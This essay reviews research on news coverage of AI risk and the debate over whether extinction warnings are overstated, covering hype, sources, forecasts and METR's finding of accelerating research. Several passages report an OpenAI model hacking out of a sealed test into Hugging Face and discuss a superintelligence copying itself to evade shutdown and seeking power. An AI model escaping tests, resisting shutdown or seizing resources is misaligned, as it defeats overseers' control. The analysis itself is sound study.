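The labels can't distinguish AI that causes a danger from AI that prevents one, so two researchers read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraud and exam cheating. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30 percent.

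Interest in superhuman machines did not drive the change. Artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, appeared in about 1.9 percent of articles both before and after the launch. The number of those articles rose from 15 to 100, so a general news reader would have come across the idea much more often. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement on AI Risk, so it misses most of the coverage of extinction that followed.

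Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage more cautious and "even alarmist". Their figures support the first description but not the second. Alarmist coverage exaggerates a danger, and a count of sentences about fraud can't show whether journalists exaggerated fraud. Content analysis can show that coverage became more worried, but judging whether the worry was excessive requires evidence about the technology. The same limit applies to hype, since a promise that sounds extravagant may come true.

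Roe and Perkins, who studied headlines from some of the same months, call the portrayal of AI complex and at times paradoxical. Magalhães and Smit think the choice between hype and alarm overlooks what they have in common. In The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo, they found a recurring idea that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, though nobody knows whether for better or worse. They call this "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change and portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling over its direction.

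Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of large technology companies even when they weren't promoting them. On this view, newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Magalhães concedes that the companies have the power to make AI hard to avoid, so some of the apparent fatalism may be accurate reporting. But the criticism fits Entman's point about omitted remedies, because readers may never consider stopping AI if every article assumes it is coming.

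### Do journalists describe chatbots as people?

Critics of hype often object to human-like descriptions of AI, because "the chatbot understands" suggests more ability than "the chatbot produces text". Nguyen and Wischnewski looked for such descriptions in a set of 18,032 articles on AI, 1,631 of which concentrated on language models. Of those 1,631, 742 described the model as an agent that did things, and 144 (8.8 percent) attributed mental abilities such as thinking to it. None of the articles attributed emotions to a model.

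According to Nguyen and Wischnewski, the habit was unusually common in The New York Times, Singapore's Straits Times and the news agency AFP, but its frequency did not differ significantly between regions of the world. This suggests that house style matters more than national culture.

Journalists also used human-like language for different purposes. Some repeated a company's description of its product, some used "thinks" as shorthand, and others used human terms as insults, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters". A count of human-like descriptions is therefore a poor measure of hype. But explicit corrections were rare, with only about 6 percent of the sentences that had a language model as their subject denying that it could do something.

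Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences about AI that described it in human terms fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent after ChatGPT's launch. A trend in celebrity news explains much of the fall. In 2022, new image generators inspired stories about what AI "thinks" a famous person will look like at 50 or 60, and these stories accounted for more than a fifth of such sentences before the launch. Once chatbots arrived, phrases such as "AI said" became more common.

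The two people who classified these sentences, a computer scientist and a social scientist, agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent of them. The computer scientist tended to see ordinary technical terms or no human-like language, while the social scientist saw more elaborate humanising. Their results are percentages of sentences, whereas the 8.8 percent that Nguyen and Wischnewski report is a percentage of articles, so the figures are not directly comparable. Human-like description seems to be specific to this technology, since Graves-Sandriman found it as a frame in British news about generative AI but not in news about big data.

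### Do sources set the tone?

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen made the best-known case that industry leads the coverage. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises their evidence. Nearly 60 percent of British articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk featured in 12 percent of the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether a product containing AI was the best solution to the problem it was said to solve.

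The academics in the coverage were not very diverse either. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied which AI researchers appeared in British and American news over 30 years. Ryazanov and colleagues report that, in this study, the ten most cited scholars took up 70 percent of the space, women made up 6 percent of the sample, and researchers with industry ties had an advantage over those at universities.

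These studies show who gets into the news but don't connect an article's sources to its tone. Vicsek and colleagues made that connection by recording whether an article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it discussed. They counted university researchers working on the product as having a stake, because those researchers may also be attached to it or hoping for funding.

| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
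|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody invested in the product, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that quoted other sources were more critical in tone. Of the 32 that quoted former employees of a company, 56 percent stressed costs and 31 percent benefits. One of these former employees was Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her after a dispute. Of the articles that quoted politicians, 63 percent stressed costs, as did seven of the eight that quoted activists.

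The kind of story could explain both an article's tone and its choice of sources, so a link between the two does not show that developers make articles favourable or that former employees make them critical. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one investigating a wrongful dismissal calls the person who was dismissed.

A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this could create. Suppose that 80 percent of launch stories and 5 percent of stories about controversies are favourable, whoever appears in them. Suppose also that launches make up 88 percent of the articles that quote only invested people and 10 percent of those that quote none. The share of favourable articles would then be

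0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 5% = 71% with only invested sources

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5% with no invested sources

This is almost exactly the gap that Vicsek and colleagues found, even though sources have no effect on tone in the example. Real newspapers are unlikely to show such a clean split, but the published comparison doesn't control for the kind of story, so it can't rule this explanation out.

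The contrast between 71 and 12 percent has another weakness, because the 41 articles in the last row include some that quote nobody. A columnist who writes without interviews may be critical for reasons unrelated to sources. The first two rows make a fairer comparison, since all those articles quote someone invested in the product. Articles that also quote other people are favourable 25 percentage points less often. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance in sampling, but reporters may look for more sources when a topic is already controversial.

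Newspapers differed even when they used the same kinds of sources. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 percent in the Times stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in the Journal. Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists had added their own objections in such critical articles. A reporter can therefore quote only the developer and still write a critical article, and some newspapers encourage this more than others.

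Zai and colleagues provide a better test because their human coders assigned each frame to the person who expressed it. Journalists expressed 62.6 percent of the frames in their own voice, business people 13.4 percent and scientists 11.5 percent. Three of the six categories had a favourable and an unfavourable side. Across those three combined, business people were favourable 85 percent of the time, journalists 78 percent, scientists 77 percent, politicians 75 percent, and members of civil society, such as campaigners and ordinary citizens, 61 percent.

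Business people were thus the most enthusiastic group, but they spoke too rarely to account for the overall tone. Removing everything they said would lower the favourable share only from 77 to 76 percent. This calculation leaves out three categories that weren't classed as favourable or unfavourable, including scientific uncertainty and ethics, where much criticism would fall. It also doesn't measure companies' indirect influence, since a journalist may absorb enthusiasm from a press release or briefing and repeat it without quoting anyone.

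An article's tone can differ from the opinions of the politicians it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles quoting politicians were mostly critical, while Zai and colleagues found that politicians themselves mostly spoke favourably. Differences between countries may explain part of this. But a politician can also defend AI in an article about its misuse, and a study that codes whole articles would associate that politician with criticism.

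The way journalists frame a topic also seems to influence whom they interview, just as their sources influence the frame. *AI hype in journalism*, the overview of a *Digital Journalism* special issue on AI hype, reports that stories about automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, but that journalists turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant frame.

Vicsek and colleagues recommend that journalists quote more people from civil society, along with policymakers and critical scholars. These sources could give readers information that developers lack or prefer not to mention, even if an article's overall tone stays the same. Their effect on coverage of catastrophe is harder to predict from articles written in 2021 and 2022, when people with a stake in AI mostly appeared alongside its benefits. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies, whatever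 their motives, signed a warning of extinction from AI, which gave journalists who quoted them an alarming story from the sources with the largest stake in the technology.

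## Why do some commentators call the danger overstated?

Commentators who call the danger overstated make three main arguments, which news reports often merge. Some say that AI is far from able to kill everyone, and that building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do. Others say that AI's present harms deserve the attention that extinction is getting. A smaller group expects AI to transform society but thinks that institutions, more than the technology, will determine how fast.

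In his column *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball disputed a forecast of extinction, listed abuses of AI that need new laws and suggested that talk of doom can be a kind of salesmanship. Scholars use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads a company's inflated claims by accepting them. Each of Ball's points needs different evidence. For example, a new mathematical proof by an AI system counts against the view that AI is immature, but has no bearing on whether lawmakers should deal with fraud first.

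Some commentators who reject warnings of extinction still consider AI dangerous. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of catastrophe warnings, predicted in October 2026 that AI would cause deaths, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). He wanted more regulation and thought letting companies police themselves was inadequate. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause but not the Statement on AI Risk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on AI.

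### Could AI kill everyone, and who would know?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent.

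Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), addressed to the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus lists four conditions for AI to kill everyone. Machines would have to try to take over the world, which Marcus doesn't expect any time soon. They would have to be superintelligent, which Marcus presumes they eventually will be. People would have to be unable to unplug them. Even then, the machines would need a way to kill every last human, and Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how they would do it. Marcus thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

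Requiring four conditions makes extinction less likely, but how much less depends on the probability of each. If each had an even chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of extinction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, which is not far from Hubinger's figure. For the chance to be one in a million, the conditions would have to average about 3 percent each. Marcus's argument therefore depends on at least one condition being very unlikely, and the best candidate is the last one.

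Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, also argued that killing everybody would be harder than many people believe. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8 billion people, for example, would still leave 800,000 alive. But many warnings of catastrophe are about mass death or a collapse that people never recover from, so this argument addresses only warnings of human extinction.

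Marcus accepts that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could report what people there were thinking. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026), written a day before the reply to Cooper, Marcus called this account plausible and disconcerting, but said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon. Marcus sees little reason to think that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field, and complains that the media rarely distinguish between knowing what insiders think and understanding the wider world.

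Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable forecasters. The column relies mostly on their forecasting record. For instance, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which dismayed people who develop drugs. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked its way out of a test. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all, because anyone could have made up the same story without inside knowledge.

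Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent, a figure Ball considers baseless. Shendruk (2026) similarly objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, published in Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall linked such estimates to venture capital culture, in which young founders pitch fantastical profits to investors. But he thought critics on the left were too quick to dismiss the warnings as another industry ploy.

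These are good reasons not to defer to insiders, but weaker reasons to think the danger is small, since an unfounded guess can be too low as well as too high. Supporting Ball's stronger claim would require comparing insiders' forecasts with outsiders', not just citing a few bad predictions by famous insiders. Past false alarms are also weak evidence that the danger is small. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

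The forecasts also cover different periods. In his headline, Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, which was roughly Coxon's date. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covers the decade to 2036, although Shendruk describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. Someone could be very confident that extinction won't happen by 2030 and much less confident about 2036.

By late 2026, the claim that AI was too immature to be dangerous had become harder to defend. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged that the October results could be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, but said they could also come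 from a method that works only where software can check every answer. He thought OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer some evidence for this second possibility. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Defeating humanity would also be an open-ended task, and none of these results shows a system that could do it. But mathematical ability of this kind rules out the older assurance that AI can only imitate what people have already worked out.

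In the hacking incident, the OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball argues that the AI was not out of control, because the operators could have switched it off at any time, "had they been paying attention".

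That proviso is important for an argument that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The team, mostly philosophers, took three arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs, rewrote them as numbered premises and checked each step. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the team has a link to one side of the dispute.)

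Some commentators argue that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it, and could intervene at each. People could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reject the premise that reaching a checkpoint gives people a real chance to stop. A superintelligence could foresee an attempt to switch it off and copy itself elsewhere. They consider declining to build one more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and companies would have to cooperate. No leading company paused after the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

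Part of this rebuttal skips a step. The team defines a superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything and then infers that it would get around each obstacle, but Marcus wants someone to spell out that inference. In the OpenAI incident, there was an off switch, but nobody was watching. This is better evidence against relying on checkpoints because the incident didn't require a superintelligence.

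Ball instead faults OpenAI and argues that reports of a model that had "gone rogue" misdirected the blame. Swoboda and colleagues assess a general version of this argument, which holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, so people should correct those failings and needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. They find the premise either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly, and their combined work might still be dangerous. If that also counts as a human failing, so does every technological disaster, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. The conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because people may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. A company that wants to secure its tests, for instance, has to imagine how a model might escape.

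According to a review in Lawfare, the argument that AI will cause human extinction depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer found that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled these questions, and their critics haven't either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus advised readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

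### Do present harms deserve the attention instead?

In June 2023, a month after the Statement on AI Risk, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that talk of doom fuelled a race between nations, helped technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. That August, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, naming wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers.

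Bender also objects to the term "AI" itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text and match photographs of faces, and grouping them together helps companies suggest that one technology can do everything. On this view, a warning that "AI" could kill everyone has no clear subject. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, also reject responsible use as a middle ground, because they think the problems lie in the systems themselves and the companies behind them.

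The point about vocabulary is fair, but a particular system can be dangerous whatever people call it. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that dismissing the technology also has a political downside, because the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right.

The priority argument usually includes the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or action away from present harms. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks such talk can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Swoboda and colleagues looked for the effects that this hypothesis predicts:

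- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction.
- **Influence of executives.** Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries. In tobacco and energy they typically used their influence to play risks down.
- **Companies' public statements.** Companies still respond to present harms that could damage their brands. Google's chief executive called biased output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.
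- **Legislation.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what distraction would lead one to expect.

The team also disputes the assumption that attention to one risk must take attention from another, though it accepts some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. These examples are few and stop in 2024, so they can't rule out distraction during the burst of coverage in September 2026. Experiments on readers can test for distraction more directly. But Swoboda and colleagues show that critics had claimed distraction more often than they had demonstrated it.

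### How sure does a critic need to be?

The philosopher Huw Price answered the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is a slogan for the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this principle when they accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sees no need to choose between present and future dangers, partly because decisions made now can constrain later ones.

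As a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. This limit demands extraordinary confidence from anyone who dismisses the warnings. Suppose that a critic has confidence *c* that the warnings are baseless, and that if the critic is wrong, the chance of extinction is *q*. Even if the danger is zero when the critic is right, the overall chance of extinction is

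p = (1 − c) × q

Taking Hubinger's 10 percent for *q* and a world population of 8 billion gives these results:

| Critic's confidence | Remaining chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

Even a critic who is 99 percent sure leaves a risk 10,000 times higher than Price's limit. The comparison is rough, because it sets the risk of a single flight against the risk over a decade. But even a limit of one in 10,000 would require the critic to be 99.99 percent sure. Price thinks Nature's editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

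Such reasoning can justify almost any fear. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and describes stakes so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if the story is almost certainly false. If somebody warned that radio signals from Earth would attract hostile aliens, few people could honestly put the chance below one in 10 million, but most would still keep the radio stations open.

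Price accepts this objection as reasonable and replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise an alarm. Price adds that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But a mugger can also claim 10 percent, so a high probability helps only if the claim deserves some weight. Price's case therefore depends on the same question about expertise that Marcus and Ball raise.

Price cites the space shuttle Challenger as a case where others should have trusted the experts. It exploded in 1986 after NASA overrode engineers' warnings about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers, without large statistical trials, put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Experts can evidently give useful warnings without good data, but the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part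 that failed and had identified how it would fail. Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is much less direct in AI.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, places the burden of proof on Yudkowsky and Soares, calling their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. This standard conflicts less with Price's than it seems to, because the reviewer is asking what it would take to believe that superintelligence will kill everyone, while Price is asking what it would take to ignore the possibility. People can take precautions against a disaster they don't expect, as they do when they insure their houses against fire.

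Insurance usually costs little, though, whereas the reviewer objects to a proposal that would effectively outlaw promising AI research. Price's principle is a good reason to study the risk and test new systems, but a ban would need a further argument about what society would lose and how much the danger would fall. Marcus argues that the money people worried about catastrophe have spent on AI safety has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem. This is probably the best support for putting present harms first. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk of extinction, a law against deepfake pornography may do more good, however large the numbers in the table. But the problem may still be solvable, and researchers are unlikely to find out without working on it.

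### What if institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues, who criticise warnings of catastrophe, call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects on society will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" broadly, to include electricity and the internet, and contrasted their view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI almost as a separate species.

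The 2026 essay, which announced a new nonprofit research organisation called STABL, charts opinions by how seriously people take two things: AI's potential, and the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. According to Kapoor and colleagues, company leaders who expect a century of progress within a few years take the potential seriously but overlook the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's improvement as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite corner of the chart understand the bottlenecks well but use them to protect existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

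Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts say superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may reply that AI can speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but ask whether regulators could make them faster and more efficient.

In Entman's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's frame differs from the catastrophe frame mainly in the remedy it proposes. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. This makes a less dramatic story than salvation or extinction. The magazine Prospect contrasted the pair with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts powerful AI with unknowable and dangerous goals, and described their 2025 paper as important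 but "much less hyped".

The Substack writer oliviahelens replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that governance and progress on alignment are urgently needed. The first claim may be right, but it is about readers' motives and doesn't refute the essay's argument.

A more serious problem is that bottlenecks protect people best when AI needs their permission. A hospital can refuse to use a diagnostic system, and a regulator can refuse to approve a drug. But the OpenAI model didn't need Hugging Face's permission, and a criminal can use a capable model without applying for a licence. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it.

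AI companies may also have few bottlenecks, because a company that builds a better system can use it immediately. If AI agents could do open-ended research, each generation could help build the next. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on this process, called recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues think it should be measured, and they plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models. The rejected papers support their view for now, but a series of papers that satisfied the reviewers would count against it.

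A takeover would probably need more than clever research. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and colleagues that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres. It would therefore have reason to preserve humanity, at least until machines could run the entire economy. Swoboda's team replies that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into infrastructure. Those abilities might give it great power over people, but they don't explain how power stations and chip factories would keep running without people. A superintelligence would depend on people less as companies automated more of this work, so this dependence offers better protection against extinction by 2030 than against extinction later.

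## Why do others warn of catastrophe, and what do their percentages mean?

People who warn of catastrophe mostly give the same argument. AI will speed up AI research until it produces systems far more capable than people. Nobody can reliably give such systems the goals their makers intend, and a system with other goals would have reason to take power and resist correction. Competition will keep companies from waiting for a solution. There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up research and that companies are reluctant to wait, but the rest is mostly theory and forecast. People who take the argument seriously put the chance of disaster from about 10 percent to near certainty. Their percentages are hard to compare because they often refer to different disasters over different periods.

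### From faster research to catastrophe

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

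AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's evidence is compatible with a wide range of figures. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

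For the argument to work, the acceleration has to compound. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A simplified example shows what compounding depends on. Suppose that each generation of AI makes research *s* times faster, but that each new generation takes *d* times as much research as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the one *n* generations later takes

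12 × (d / s)ⁿ months

With s = 2 and d = 1, successive generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fit into two years. With d = 2, every generation takes 12 months. With d = 3, progress slows even though AI helps more with each generation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but nobody knows how quickly the remaining problems will get harder.

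Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually accept that AI may automate this research. They doubt that the resulting AI would surpass experts in every other field, because that may require data that companies can gather only slowly. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers progressed faster partly because they had more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training that METR ruled out as a cause.

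The next step in the argument is about goals, and its best-known version is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write in its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it contains energy, though people later invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost none.

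Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so systems with different goals would tend to pursue these same subgoals. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A superintelligence would therefore not have to hate people to kill them. In a sympathetic review of the book, UnHerd (2025) quoted a well-known line about people being "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

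Marcus rejects the forecast of extinction but agrees that nobody has demonstrated a solution to the alignment problem. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment did something its operators hadn't intended, but one escape isn't evidence of a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from how training works that such goals will arise, but they haven't observed them in a superintelligence, because none exists.

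Current systems don't appear capable of a takeover. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

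The evidence on competition is easier to see. No leading company paused after the open letter of 2023, and Axios describes investors pressing companies to build quickly and rivals in China and the United States giving away powerful models. The claim that companies would carry on after a much clearer warning is a prediction about how people would behave, and governments could change the outcome.

### Near certainty, one in ten, and not knowing

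In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but they don't think companies are certain to build it. Someone who gave a 95 percent chance of extinction if companies build superintelligence, and a 50 percent chance that they do, would put the overall risk from superintelligence at about 48 percent.

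They also don't claim to know when this kind of AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they write that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. UnHerd's reviewer found their argument compelling but called them outliers, and Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* rejected the argument. But Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is similarly pessimistic and has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent.

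Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent, though he told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Elon Musk has said about 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger more than 10 percent. Understanding AI reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called himself "relatively an optimist" while giving a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. A 99 percent chance would justify almost any sacrifice to stop AI, but at 15 percent humanity would probably survive, so the medicines and other benefits lost by stopping count for much more.

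Other people warn of catastrophe without relying on a number. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2025) that AI as capable as people deserves serious attention even if it arrives much later than company leaders expect, because it would be the biggest thing that ever happened. He added that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, but considers this unlikely. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

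### Why forecasters moved their dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts in both directions within two years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought the actual date was more likely than not to be later. It later added a note to the scenario to correct the impression that it was predicting 2027.

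At first, events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. By then Kokotajlo expected AI to take over software engineering in late 2029. He brought this forward to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

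METR's assessment prompted a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, estimated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. One way to reach this figure is to treat METR's 80 percent as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

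All the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

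They checked the date in several ways, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods extend recent trends from Anthropic, including employees' reports of how much AI helps them and the company's chart of how much research it has automated. If those figures are misleading, several of the forecasts will be wrong together. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but it doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

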